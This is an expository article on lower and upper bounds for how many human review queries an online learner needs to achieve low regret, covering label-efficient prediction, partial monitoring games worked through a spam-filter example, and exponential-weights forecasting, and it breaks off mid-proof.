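# How many human queries a learning agent needs: lower bounds on feedback for low-regret oversight

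## The problem and the basic concepts

Automated systems make far more decisions than people can check. A content filter may handle a million posts in a night, while a human moderator reads a few hundred in a working day. Software that learns from human judgement can therefore ask a person about only a small share of its decisions, and most of the time it has to act without knowing whether it acted well. Learning theory can partly answer how small that share can be. It does so through lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm can guarantee low losses with fewer than a certain number of queries. The relevant results come from two overlapping fields. Label-efficient prediction deals with agents that see the correct answer only when they ask for it. Partial monitoring is more general and covers repeated decisions in which the agent sees some signal but not its own loss.

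### A filter and its reviewer

One example is a filter that receives 1,000,000 items one at a time and must pass or block each. Each item is a round, and the number of rounds, $T$ = 1,000,000, is the horizon. Every item has a correct decision, which a human reviewer (the overseer) can supply on request. The filter incurs a loss of 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. It also has $N$ = 1,000 candidate policies, which are ready-made rules such as "block anything with a risk score above 0.7". It must do about as well as the best policy without knowing in advance which one that is.

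Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, set out the order of events for this kind of problem. In each round, the environment fixes the correct decision and keeps it hidden. The filter then passes or blocks the item and incurs a loss it cannot see. It may query the reviewer only after that, and if it does not, the correct decision on that item stays unknown. The filter can look up what each of the 1,000 policies would have done with the item, so it can use a single answer to grade all of them.

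Everyday feedback is often poorer than this. In the foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi mentions a spam filter whose users give feedback only on the messages that reach the inbox, so the filter learns nothing about the messages it blocks.

### Regret

The theory makes no assumption about where the items come from. A random process may generate them, or a spammer who studies the filter and adapts. Without a probability model there is no "true error rate" to aim for, so performance needs some other yardstick, and the candidate policies provide it. Regret is the filter's total loss minus the total loss of the best single policy in hindsight:

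$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(a_t, y_t) \;-\; \min_{i=1,\dots,N} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(\pi_i(x_t), y_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the item in round $t$, $a_t$ is the filter's decision, $y_t$ is the correct decision, $\pi_i(x_t)$ is the decision of policy $i$, and $\ell$ is the loss. If the filter gets 60,000 items wrong and the best policy gets 50,000 wrong, the regret is 10,000. A filter with low regret can still be bad if all the policies are bad. In this example, a filter with zero regret would still get 50,000 items wrong.

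Any filter that asks rarely has to choose at random when to ask. If it queried every hundredth item, someone who knew the schedule could put harmless items in those slots and junk in the rest. Helmbold and Panizza (1997), in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, make the same point about deterministic querying in general. Because the queries are random, regret varies from run to run even on the same stream of items, and the expected regret is the average over that randomness. If half the runs end with a regret of 8,000 and half with 12,000, the expected regret is 10,000. The average can hide large differences between runs, which is why Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also prove bounds that hold with high probability.

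The worst-case regret of an algorithm is its expected regret on the stream that suits it least. Minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can achieve. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, write it in the form

$$R^*_T = \inf_{\text{algorithms}} \; \max_{\text{streams}} \; \mathbb{E}[R]$$

Suppose there are only two algorithms and two streams. Algorithm A has expected regret 2,000 on the first stream and 30,000 on the second, while algorithm B has 12,000 and 15,000. The worst case is 30,000 for A and 15,000 for B, so the minimax regret is 15,000. B achieves it, even though A does much better on the first stream.

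Taking the maximum over streams amounts to letting an imaginary adversary choose the stream. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) distinguishes an oblivious adversary, who makes every choice before the first round, from an adaptive one, who reacts to what the learner has done so far. For example, a fixed archive of old posts is oblivious, while spammers who watch which messages get through are adaptive.

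### Growth rates and vanishing average regret

Most theorems state how regret grows with $T$ and leave out constant factors. Suppose an algorithm's regret is $5\sqrt{T} + 20$. For every $T \ge 1$ this is at most $25\sqrt{T}$, so the regret is $O(\sqrt{T})$, where $O$ denotes an upper bound on growth. It is also at least $5\sqrt{T}$, so it is $\Omega(\sqrt{T})$, where $\Omega$ denotes a lower bound. The regret is therefore $\Theta(\sqrt{T})$, which means that both bounds hold. A tilde, as in $\tilde\Theta(\sqrt{T})$, means that the statement also ignores logarithmic factors.

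The regret rates $\sqrt{T}$, $T^{2/3}$ and $T$ separate the difficulty classes of partial monitoring. Over a million rounds, they equal 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000. But the constants that these rates omit can reverse the order at a given horizon. For the filter, a regret of $0.01\,T^{2/3}$ is 100, while $5\sqrt{T}$ is 5,000. Calculating how many reviewers are needed therefore requires working out the constants.

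Regret is sublinear if $R/T$, the filter's average loss minus that of the best policy, goes to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. With $R = \sqrt{T}$, this excess is 0.01 per item after 10,000 items and 0.001 after a million. If the best policy errs on 5% of items, the filter's error rate approaches 5%. With linear regret, say $R = 0.1\,T$, the filter stays 10 percentage points worse than the best policy however many items it processes.

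A filter with sublinear regret can keep making mistakes forever. For example, a filter that makes one extra mistake at every square-numbered round (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) makes 1,000 extra mistakes in a million rounds, yet its average excess loss goes to zero. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (2021) also points out that single losses can grow without limit while the average excess vanishes, provided the large ones are rare enough. The filter's losses cannot grow this way because none exceeds 1, but the problem matters wherever one mistake can be ruinous.

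### What a lower bound proves

Suppose for simplicity that one of the 1,000 policies is perfect. If the reviewer labelled every item, the filter could follow the majority of the policies that have not yet been wrong. Each mistake would eliminate at least half of the remaining policies, so, as Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show, the filter would make at most $\lfloor \log_2 N \rfloor$ mistakes with $N$ policies, or 9 with 1,000.

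Now limit the filter to an expected $m$ = 300 queries. Helmbold and Panizza prove that an adversary can force at least $2T/(9m)$ expected mistakes on a filter that follows the majority, as long as $m \le N/3$. In this case that is about 741. The proof is short:

1. The adversary cuts the stream into $3m$ = 900 blocks of about 1,111 items and assigns one policy to each block. In its own block a policy blocks everything. In all other blocks it passes everything.
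2. The adversary picks one of these 900 policies at random and makes it the perfect one. The right thing to do is then to block every item in that policy's block and to pass the rest of the stream.
3. Until the filter queries an item in the special block, every answer it gets is "pass", which tells it only that one more policy is wrong. With 300 expected queries spread over 900 blocks, the chance that it asks anything in the special block is at most one third.
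4. Otherwise it follows the majority and passes all 1,111 items, every one of them wrongly. Two thirds of 1,111 is about 741.

The 741 is an average over the adversary's random choice, so at least one of the 900 possible streams must be at least that bad. Considering only majority-following filters loses little generality, because Helmbold and Panizza also show that the best possible algorithm follows the majority, except that it flips a coin when the remaining policies split evenly or its queries have run out.

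The theorem rules out any guarantee that a filter of this kind, with 300 queries, will make fewer than 700 expected mistakes on every stream of a million items. For every algorithm there is a bad stream, and different algorithms may have different bad streams. The theorem does not predict that a particular filter will do badly on the posts it receives. If all 1,000 policies agree on every item, the filter makes no mistakes and needs no queries, and an operator who counts 20 errors in a million items has not refuted the theorem. The hard stream is also unusual, because all the useful information is in one block out of 900.

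A lower bound also doesn't show that 741 is achievable. Showing that requires an upper bound, which comes from an algorithm and a proof that limits its mistakes. Helmbold and Panizza give a simple algorithm that queries with probability $m/T$ whenever the remaining policies disagree and makes at most $(T-m)\log_2 N / m$ expected mistakes. For the filter this is about 33,200. The best achievable worst case lies somewhere between the two figures, which differ by a factor of roughly 45. Theorists would call this tight up to a logarithmic factor, but the gap might still matter to someone paying reviewers.

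### Policy classes and their richness

The policy class is the set of rules the agent is compared against. The size of a finite class of $N$ policies is usually measured by $\log N$, which only doubles when $N goes from 1,000 to 1,000,000. But many natural classes are infinite. Suppose each item has a risk score between 0 and 1, and a policy blocks the items that score above some threshold. There is one policy for every number in the interval, so $\log N$ is infinite, and theorists use two other measures instead.

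The first of them, the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), is the size of the largest set of items that the class can label in every possible way. A single item with score 0.5 can receive either label, since a threshold of 0.4 blocks it and a threshold of 0.6 passes it. With two items, such as 0.3 and 0.7, no threshold blocks the lower one and passes the higher one. Thresholds therefore have VC dimension 1, the lowest value possible for a class whose rules disagree on any item.

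The Littlestone dimension replaces the fixed set of items with a tree, in which the next item may depend on earlier answers. It is the depth of the deepest tree such that, whatever answers the adversary gives, some policy in the class agrees with all of them. For the threshold class, the adversary can start with an item at 0.5. If the answer is "block", the threshold lies below 0.5 and the next item is 0.25; if the answer is "pass", the next item is 0.75. After any number of answers, an interval of possible thresholds remains, so the adversary can contradict the learner's prediction every time and the Littlestone dimension of thresholds is infinite.

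*Learning with Simulators* (2026) records the standard result that when the Littlestone dimension is infinite, an adversary can force a regret of $T/2$ on any learner, even though some policy in the class is right every time. For the filter, that means 500,000 errors, no better than coin flipping. This happens even if the reviewer labels every item, so no query budget can prevent it. If the items instead arrive as independent random draws from a fixed distribution, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning, as Blanchard and Kpotufe recall, and thresholds become easy to learn. The assumption about who chooses the items can therefore matter more than the number of queries.

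Finite precision limits the Littlestone dimension. A filter that records scores to three decimals has only about 1,000 distinguishable thresholds, and Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, give the Littlestone dimension of such a chain as $\lfloor \log_2 1000 \rfloor = 9$. This matches the 9 in the majority argument above because the Littlestone dimension is exactly the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner with full feedback, provided some policy is perfect. For any finite class, it lies between the VC dimension and $\log_2 N$, an ordering set out in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (2017), so the Littlestone dimension of any class of 1,000 policies is at most 9.

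### Two ways of counting queries

An operator can limit queries with a fixed budget, which lets the filter ask at most $m$ times, say 10,000. The aim is then to minimize regret within that limit. Alternatively, the operator can assign each query a penalty $c$, in the same units as the loss from a wrong decision, and minimize regret plus $c$ times the number of queries.

The choice between a query budget and a price per query can change which algorithm is best. Suppose one filter uses 5,000 queries and has a regret of 20,000, while a second uses 20,000 queries and has a regret of 10,000. At a price of 0.1 per query, regret plus the charge for queries totals 20,500 for the first filter and 12,000 for the second, so the second is better. At a price of 1, the totals are 25,000 and 30,000, so the first is better. A budget of 10,000 queries rules out the second filter. A budget fits a review team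 of fixed size, and a price fits when the operator pays reviewers by the item.

Papers also differ on whether to count an error on an item the filter queries. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi count it because the filter acts before it receives the answer. Helmbold and Panizza mostly do not, reasoning that an agent can often hold the item until the answer arrives. The two counts differ by at most $m$, which matters little when queries are few compared with errors but does matter when the bound is smaller than $m$.

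### Origins

Helmbold and Panizza introduced label-efficient prediction in 1997 for problems such as text classification and speech recognition. Computers could gather documents and recordings cheaply, but labelling them took expensive human expertise. Their analysis assumed a perfect policy, an assumption that Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Gilles Stoltz later dropped. Partial monitoring came from game theory. Rustichini's *Minimizing Regret* (1998) studied a player in a repeated game who never sees the opponent's move, only a random signal that depends on both players' moves. Rustichini defined regret slightly differently from the definition used here, which Lattimore and Szepesvári trace to work by Piccolboni and Schindelhauer in 2001. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a 2016 workshop, made the link to human oversight. It proposed that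 agents receive a fixed penalty whenever they observe a reward, mainly to model rewards provided by humans, and identified the simplest version of the problem as a case of partial monitoring.

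## Writing oversight as a game and finding its difficulty class

How often an agent needs to ask depends on how much loss its mistakes cause, how much loss each query adds and what it can observe without asking. A partial monitoring game represents these with two matrices, one for losses and one for feedback. We can work out from these matrices, before the first round, whether the best achievable regret is zero or grows like $\sqrt{T}$, $T^{2/3}$ or $T$.

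### The loss matrix and the feedback matrix

A finite game has a list of actions and a list of outcomes. Each outcome describes the facts about an item that affect the loss or the feedback. The loss matrix $L$ has a row for each action and a column for each outcome, and its entry $L_{a,y}$ is the loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$. The feedback matrix $\Phi$ has the same shape, and its entry $\Phi_{a,y}$ is the symbol the agent sees. The agent knows both matrices from the start, but in each round it sees only the symbol.

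Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate this with a spam filter that has three actions. It can label a message "spam", label it "not spam", or answer "don't know", which amounts to asking the overseer. The table puts the two matrices side by side, each with one column for messages that are spam and one for genuine messages:

| Action | $L$, if spam | $L$, if genuine | $\Phi$, if spam | $\Phi$, if genuine |
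|---|---|---|---|---|
| "spam" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "not spam" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "don't know" (ask) | $c$ | $c$ | 1 | 2 |

A wrong label incurs a loss of 1, a right one a loss of 0, and asking a loss of $c$ whatever the message turns out to be. After labelling a message, the filter receives the symbol 1 whether the label was right or wrong. Only "don't know" produces different symbols for the two outcomes. Bartók (2012) points out in *The Role of Information in Online Learning* that the symbols serve only to show which entries in a row are equal, so "H" and "T" would do as well as 1 and 2 in the last row.

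This game leaves out the text of the messages, so the benchmark is the best single action, such as labelling everything "not spam", rather than the best of 1,000 policies. The filter here also has to either ask or decide on each message, whereas the filter with 1,000 policies decided first and could then ask as well. This second difference changes the difficulty class.

### Cells and neighbours

Suppose a share $p$ of the messages is spam. Over the whole stream, the average loss is $1-p$ for "spam", $p$ for "not spam" and $c$ for "don't know". The cell of an action is the set of values of $p$ at which no other action has a smaller average loss. The cells for two different prices look like this:

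```
p           0         0.25      0.5       0.75      1
c = 0.25    |not spam |    don't know     |  spam   |
c = 0.70    |     not spam      |       spam        |
```

The cells apply even when messages don't arrive at random. For any fixed stream of messages, an action is best in hindsight exactly when the stream's share of spam lies in that action's cell. With three outcomes, the line becomes a triangle and the cells become polygons. The same construction works in higher dimensions for more outcomes.

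Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring*, classify actions by the dimension of their cells. An action is Pareto optimal if its cell has the full dimension of the space, which on the line means an interval. It is degenerate if its cell has a lower dimension, such as a single point on the line, and dominated if its cell is empty. Two Pareto optimal actions are neighbours if their cells meet in a boundary one dimension lower, such as a point on the line or an edge in the triangle. At $c = 0.25$, "don't know" is a neighbour of both labels, but the labels are not neighbours of each other. At $c = 0.7$, "don't know" is dominated and the two labels are neighbours.

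A filter that knows $p$ and always uses the better label loses $\min(p, 1-p)$ per message on average. This loss is largest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals 1/2. So when $c > 1/2$, one of the labels has a lower average loss than asking at every $p$.

The threshold is 1/2 only because both kinds of mistake carry the same loss. Suppose that letting a spam message through has loss $A$ and blocking a genuine one has loss $B$. The average losses of the labels are then $Ap$ for "not spam" and $B(1-p)$ for "spam". They are equal at $p = B/(A+B)$, and their shared value there, $AB/(A+B)$, is the new threshold for $c$. With $A = 1$ and $B = 10$, the threshold is about 0.91. When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, asking can be worthwhile even if $c$ is nearly as large as the loss from the milder mistake.

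### What the agent can estimate

The cells depend only on the losses, but the feedback determines whether the agent can find out which cell it is in. To do so, the agent only has to estimate the difference between two actions' losses, which is sometimes possible even when it can't estimate each loss separately.

Two actions $a$ and $b$ are globally observable if there is a function $w$, which assigns a number to each combination of action and symbol, such that

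$$\sum_{k} w(k, \Phi_{k,y}) = L_{a,y} - L_{b,y} \quad \text{for every outcome } y.$$

The sum runs over all actions $k$. To use the function, the agent chooses each action $k$ with some probability $P_k > 0$. After playing $k$ and seeing the symbol $\sigma$, it records $w(k,\sigma)/P_k$. Dividing by $P_k$ corrects for how rarely the agent plays that action, so the recorded number has expected value $L_{a,y} - L_{b,y}$ for every outcome $y$. The sum of these numbers over many rounds estimates how far $b$ is ahead of $a$.

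For the labels "spam" and "not spam", the loss difference is −1 on a spam message and +1 on a genuine one. A suitable $w$ is −1 for "don't know" with symbol 1, +1 for "don't know" with symbol 2, and 0 for both labels. If the filter asks about one message in 100, it records −100 or +100 for each answer and 0 in all other rounds. The sum of these values is a correct estimate of the total loss difference on average, but over a million rounds its standard deviation is about 10,000, so the filter cannot reliably rank two labels whose total losses differ by much less than that.

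Local observability also restricts which actions the agent may use for the estimate. Neighbours $a$ and $b$ are locally observable if some $w$ satisfies the same equation and is nonzero only for $a$, $b$ and actions whose losses are a weighted average of theirs. Action $k$ qualifies if $L_k = \alpha L_a + (1-\alpha) L_b$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, where $L_k$ is the row of action $k$. Such an action ties with $a$ and $b$ wherever they tie, so using it to compare them when they are nearly equal adds almost no regret. If a pair is only globally observable, the agent has to play a clearly worse action each time it needs information about the pair.

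A game is globally observable if all pairs of neighbours are, and locally observable if all pairs of neighbours are locally observable.

### The classification theorem

The theorem places every game with finitely many actions and outcomes in one of four classes:

| Class | Condition | Minimax regret | Spam game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | No actions are neighbours | $0$ | $c = 0$ |
| Easy | There are neighbours, and the game is locally observable | $\Theta(\sqrt{T})$ | $0 < c \le 1/2$ |
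| Hard | The game is globally but not locally observable | $\Theta(T^{2/3})$ | $c > 1/2$ |
| Hopeless | The game is not globally observable | $\Omega(T)$ | no "don't know" action |

No finite game falls between the classes, with a regret of order $T^{0.6}$ for instance. The spam game covers all four.

At $c = 0$ the cell of "don't know" is the whole line. The label "spam" is as good as "don't know" only at $p = 1$, and "not spam" only at $p = 0$, so no actions are neighbours. The filter asks about every message and has zero regret. Bartók proves that, in general, minimax regret is zero exactly when some action is at least as good as every other on every outcome.

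When $c$ is between 0 and 1/2, "not spam" and "don't know" are neighbours. Their losses differ by $1-c$ on a spam message and by $-c$ on a genuine one. Setting $w$ to $1-c$ and $-c$ for the two symbols of "don't know", and to zero otherwise, satisfies the equation. By symmetry, the same works for "spam" and "don't know". Each estimate uses only the actions in its own pair, so the game is easy. The filter still can't compare "spam" with "not spam" without asking, but it doesn't need to because those two actions aren't neighbours.

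Lattimore and Szepesvári explain why this helps an undecided filter. Suppose $c = 0.25$ and the filter picks each label with probability 0.4 and asks with probability 0.2. One of the two labels is always wrong, so labelling contributes an expected loss of 0.4. If the filter moves the whole 0.8 to asking, that contribution falls to 0.2 and it gets an answer in every round. A filter that is unsure between the labels therefore has a reason to ask even without counting the information it gains.

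When $c = 1/2$, the cell of "don't know" shrinks to the point $p = 1/2$, so the action is degenerate. The two labels are now neighbours, and neither reveals anything. But the losses of "don't know", (1/2, 1/2), are the average of (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the definition allows $w$ to use it and the game is still easy. Bartók's thesis includes this game with all losses doubled, but leaves its rate open between $\sqrt{T}$ and $T^{2/3}$. Lattimore and Szepesvári settled such cases in 2018.

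When $c > 1/2$, "don't know" is dominated, so local observability requires an estimate built from the labels alone. Each label shows the same symbol for both outcomes and so contributes the same number to both. The labels therefore can't satisfy the equation, which requires −1 for one outcome and +1 for the other. Asking still makes the labels globally observable, so the game is hard. Each query incurs at least $c - 1/2$ more expected loss than the better label, even when the labels are nearly equal, and this raises the regret rate to $T^{2/3}$.

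The last version of the game has no "don't know" option. The filter now receives the same symbol in every round, so it behaves the same way whether the stream is all spam or has none. If it uses the label "spam" $s$ times on average, it makes $T - s$ mistakes on the first stream and $s$ on the second, so it makes at least $T/2$ on one of them. On each stream, always using the correct label would make no mistakes. The worst-case regret is therefore at least 500,000 over a million messages, and tossing a coin for each message achieves exactly that. For hopeless games, some researchers, starting with Rustichini, use a milder definition of regret that compares the agent with what is achievable given its feedback.

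Bartók also proves two results for classifying simple games. The first covers games with only two outcomes, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", where the Pareto optimal actions can be ordered by their cells along a line. The game is easy if no two adjacent actions are both uninformative. If two adjacent actions are both uninformative, the game is hopeless when no other action is informative and usually hard when one is. The exception is when the informative action is degenerate, as at $c = 1/2$. The second result is that a game with only two actions is trivial, hopeless or of order $\sqrt{T}$, and so never hard.

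### The size of the constants

The theorem leaves out constant factors. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, give upper bounds that include them. With $K$ actions, and with $V$ as the largest absolute value that $w$ needs to take, the minimax regret is at most

$$V K^{3/2} \sqrt{8T \ln K} \ \text{ (locally observable)}, \qquad 3\,(TKV)^{2/3} \left(\tfrac{\ln K}{2}\right)^{1/3} \ \text{ (globally observable)}.$$

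The spam game has $K = 3$. At $c = 0.25$ the best choice of $w$ has $V = 1/2$, and for $c > 1/2$ it has $V = 1$. Over a million messages, the regret bounds are about 7,700 for the easy version and 51,000 for the hard one. Their proof shows that algorithms with this regret exist but does not construct them. Their paper on exploration by optimisation later gave an efficient algorithm with bounds of the same order in $T$.

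$V$ can be very large. The same work gives a general upper limit on $V$ of $\sqrt{d}\,(1+K)^{d/2}$ for $d$ outcomes, and conjectures that exponential growth in $d$ is unavoidable in general. With 3 actions and 10 outcomes, the limit is about 3,200. With that value, the regret bound for an easy game over a million rounds is about 50 million, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed a million. An oversight arrangement with many outcomes may therefore belong to the easy class and still not allow low regret over any realistic horizon.

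### Low regret can require more queries

"Easy" and "hard" refer to how fast regret grows, and an easy game can need far more queries than a hard one. For example, if $c = 0.25$ and each message is independently spam with probability 0.4, asking about every one of a million messages gives a total loss of 250,000. Labelling them all "not spam" gives a loss of about 400,000, and labelling them all "spam" gives more, so the best fixed action is to ask every time.

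Each message that the filter labels without asking adds at least 0.15 to its expected regret. To keep regret below 7,700, it can label at most about 51,000 messages this way and has to ask about the other 949,000. If the review team could answer only 10,000 queries, the regret would be at least 148,500. For any $c < 1/2$, each message labeled without asking adds at least a fixed positive amount of expected regret whenever $p$ lies strictly between $c$ and $1-c$.

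In the hard game, where $c = 0.75$, every query on a random stream adds at least 0.25 to the expected regret, because the better label has an expected loss of at most 0.5. A filter with a regret of 51,000 can therefore have made at most 204,000 queries. Since regret grows only as $T^{2/3}$, the share of messages it queries goes to zero as the stream gets longer. To work out how many reviewers to hire, an operator needs to know where $p$ lies as well as the game's difficulty class. Even in the easy game with $c = 0.25$, a stream with 5% spam leaves little room for queries, as each one adds 0.2 to the regret.

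### Who proved the theorem

The proof took several groups 17 years. In 2001 Antonio Piccolboni and Christian Schindelhauer introduced global observability and showed that every finite game either has linear regret or allows a regret of $O(T^{3/4})$. In 2006 Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz lowered the second bound to $O(T^{2/3})$ and proved that this rate is the best possible for one game, a variant of label-efficient prediction. In Bartók's version of that game, asking incurs the same loss as a mistake, which makes it the spam game at $c = 1$. It remained unclear which games allow a faster rate.

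*An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring* (Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári, 2012) describes the next steps. Bartók, Dávid Pál and Szepesvári classified almost all games with two outcomes in 2010. A year later they introduced local observability and classified all finite games in which the outcomes are independent random draws. They conjectured that the same classes apply when an adversary chooses the outcomes, and Dean Foster and Alexander Rakhlin soon supported this with an algorithm. A 2014 paper by Bartók, Foster, Pál, Rakhlin and Szepesvári covered all adversarial games except those with degenerate actions.

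Degenerate actions were difficult because they can be informative even though they are never the only best action, and existing algorithms played them too rarely. Lattimore and Szepesvári solved this with an algorithm that shifts some probability from two neighbours to the degenerate actions between them, which leaves the expected loss unchanged. They also found that the two earlier proofs for adversarial games had wrongly exchanged an expectation and a maximum. Their upper bound for easy games had an extra logarithmic factor, which they removed a year later in their information-theoretic paper.

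### Linear games

Finite loss matrices become unmanageably large when there are many independent facts about an item. Suppose a chatbot can choose among 20 replies, and a reviewer would accept or reject each one. There are $2^{20}$ possible combinations of verdicts, so the matrix has more than a million columns.

*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) describes a model that avoids this. The unknown state of the world is a vector, and both the reward of an action and the signal it produces are linear functions of that vector, with random noise added to the signal. The chatbot's problem then needs a vector of only 20 numbers, one for each reply. Finite games with random outcomes are a special case in which the vector contains the probabilities of the outcomes. The same four classes apply, with analogous observability conditions. A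 single algorithm, information-directed sampling, achieves nearly the best rate in all of them. In each round it balances expected regret against expected information gain.

In that model the hidden vector stays fixed. Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, let an adversary choose a new one in each round. They prove lower bounds of order $\sqrt{T}$, $T^{2/3}$ and $T$ for the three non-trivial classes, up to logarithmic factors, and give an algorithm that matches the first two. Their bounds also depend on how well the signals are aligned with the losses. In one of their examples, the signal after an action is $\varepsilon$ times that action's loss plus $1-\varepsilon$ times the average loss of all actions. A reviewer who grades mostly by the general quality of the options would produce feedback like this.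 The game is easy for every $\varepsilon > 0$, but the agent has to divide differences between signals by $\varepsilon$ to recover differences between losses. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this multiplies any noise by 100.

The classification does not extend to all games with infinitely many outcomes. Di Gennaro and colleagues cite Lattimore's result that for every exponent between 1/2 and 1, some game with finitely many actions has minimax regret of roughly $T$ to that power.

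### Games with context

A real filter reads the message before it decides, so in contextual partial monitoring the agent first sees a context $x$, such as the text. The probabilities of the outcomes depend on $x$, and regret compares the agent with a policy that takes the best action for each context. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) explains why the easy and hard classes keep their rates in $T$. The lower bounds carry over because an ordinary game is a contextual game in which the context is always the same, and existing general-purpose algorithms achieve matching upper bounds. In every round, those algorithms have to solve an optimization problem for which no efficient method is known. The paper replaces that step with simple exploration rules that work with any type of prediction model, including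 neural networks.

Context can greatly reduce the number of queries. If $p(x)$ is the probability that message $x$ is spam, the best policy asks only when $p(x)$ lies between $c$ and $1-c$. A stream with 40% spam may consist almost entirely of messages that are obviously spam or obviously genuine. If 5% of a million messages fall in the uncertain range, the best policy asks about those 50,000, while the best fixed action without context asks about all one million.

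Balagopalan and colleagues also apply their method to choosing between two language models. A weak model answers with negligible loss, and a router either serves that answer or queries a strong model, whose answer counts as correct, at a loss of 1. Serving an answer that the strong model would have contradicted incurs a larger loss, say 5. The router should then query the strong model whenever the probability of disagreement exceeds 1/5. It learns whether the models disagree only when it queries the strong one. This two-action game is easy. In experiments on this task and on a synthetic version of the spam game, the new method outperformed earlier ones.

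These guarantees assume that the prediction model can represent the true relation between contexts and outcomes. An adversary may choose the contexts, but the relation must stay fixed. A spammer who starts writing junk mail in the style of ordinary mail changes the relation and violates the assumption.

### Modelling errors that change the class

A small change to either matrix can move a game to another class. Several mistakes are easy to make when describing an oversight arrangement:

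- Treating a query as a replacement for the decision when it comes on top of the decision. If the filter always labels the message and can then also ask, the losses of "spam and ask" are $(c, 1+c)$ and those of "not spam and ask" are $(1+c, c)$. Each is worse by $c$ than the same label without a query, so both are dominated. The two labels are then neighbours, and the game is hard at every positive price, not just above 1/2.

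- Deleting actions because they are never the best choice. In the spam game with $c > 1/2$, "don't know" is such an action, and without it the game is hopeless. Duplicate actions, which have identical losses, also need care. If one of them produces more informative feedback, removing it can turn an easy game into a hard one.

- Giving all mistakes the same loss. Suppose asking costs 0.7, a missed spam message costs 1 and a blocked genuine message costs 10. The threshold is 0.91 and the game is easy. An analyst who sets both mistakes to 1 gets a threshold of 0.5 and concludes that the game is hard.

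- Counting on feedback that does not arrive, or overlooking feedback that does. If recipients reported every spam message that reached them, the label "not spam" would be informative and the game would be easy even with $c > 1/2$. If they rarely bother to report, it is still hard.

- Assuming that the overseer is always right. The feedback matrix has no room for random errors, because the action and the outcome together determine the symbol. To allow for errors, an outcome has to specify both what the message is and what the overseer would answer. The losses depend on the first and the feedback on the second. Unless some further assumption connects the two, the game is hopeless at any positive price.

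- Allowing for states of the world that cannot occur. Kirschner and colleagues give an example with no feedback in which one action always has reward 1 and the other reward 0. The game is trivial if the hidden vector has to be a probability distribution. If the model also permits vectors with negative entries, the second action can be better, and the game becomes hopeless.

A related problem is that the class describes the worst case, even when every outcome in the matrices is possible. For example, a pricing game where the seller sees only whether each customer buys is a hard game in general, but Bartók and colleagues obtain regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, under additional assumptions about the customers. Their algorithm doesn't need to know that the assumptions hold.

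The price $c$ is also easy to get wrong. Reviewers on a fixed salary cost nothing extra per message, so an operator might set $c = 0$. The game is then trivial, and the solution is to ask about all million messages, which no team of normal size could read. The real constraint is how many messages the team can read, and the two matrices cannot represent it because they are the same in every round, however many queries the filter has already used.

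## Computing the bound for a fixed number of queries

Suppose the review team can answer 10,000 queries while the filter works through its 1,000,000 items. Label-efficient prediction can represent a limit like this, which the loss and feedback matrices cannot. The smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee with at most $m$ queries is of order

$$T\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{m}}.$$

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, gave an algorithm that achieves this rate and proved that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The rate applies when the reviewer answers after the decision. For reviewers who answer before it, Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, found a faster rate once $m$ exceeds about $T^{2/3}$.

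### The forecaster

The algorithm is called exponential weights, or Hedge, and here it comes with random queries. It keeps a weight for each of the $N$ policies, and all weights start at 1. In every round the filter takes these steps:

1. It picks a policy at random, with probability proportional to the policy's weight, and does what that policy recommends for the item.
2. It tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability $q = m/T$. On tails it asks nothing and leaves all weights as they are.
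3. On heads it queries the reviewer, looks up which policies were wrong about the item, and divides each policy's loss $\ell_i$ by $q$ to get an estimated loss $\tilde\ell_i = \ell_i/q$.
4. It multiplies the weight of each policy by $e^{-\eta \tilde\ell_i}$, where $\eta$ is a fixed number called the learning rate.

Dividing by $q$ makes the estimated loss correct on average, as in partial monitoring. With 10,000 queries, $q$ is 0.01, so each error on a queried item counts as 100 errors.

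Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi set the learning rate to $\eta = \sqrt{2m\ln N}/T$, which is about 0.00037 for the filter. Each error on a queried item then lowers a policy's weight by about 3.6%. A policy that makes 100 more of these errors than another, or 1% of the 10,000 answers, ends up with about 1/41 of the other's weight.

The filter has to spread its queries over the whole stream. If it used them all on the first 10,000 items, one policy could be best up to that point and a different one afterwards, and the filter would have no feedback to detect the change. It doesn't have to change policies often, however. In a "lazy" version of the algorithm, the filter draws a new policy only after a query, so it switches at most once per query. The same regret bound holds for every stream that is fixed in advance.

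### The upper bound

The proof tracks the total weight of all policies, $W_t$, which starts at $N$. At the end, the total is at least as large as the weight of any single policy $i$. If $\tilde L_i$ is the sum of that policy's estimated losses, then

$$\ln \frac{W_T}{W_0} \;\ge\; -\eta \tilde L_i - \ln N.$$

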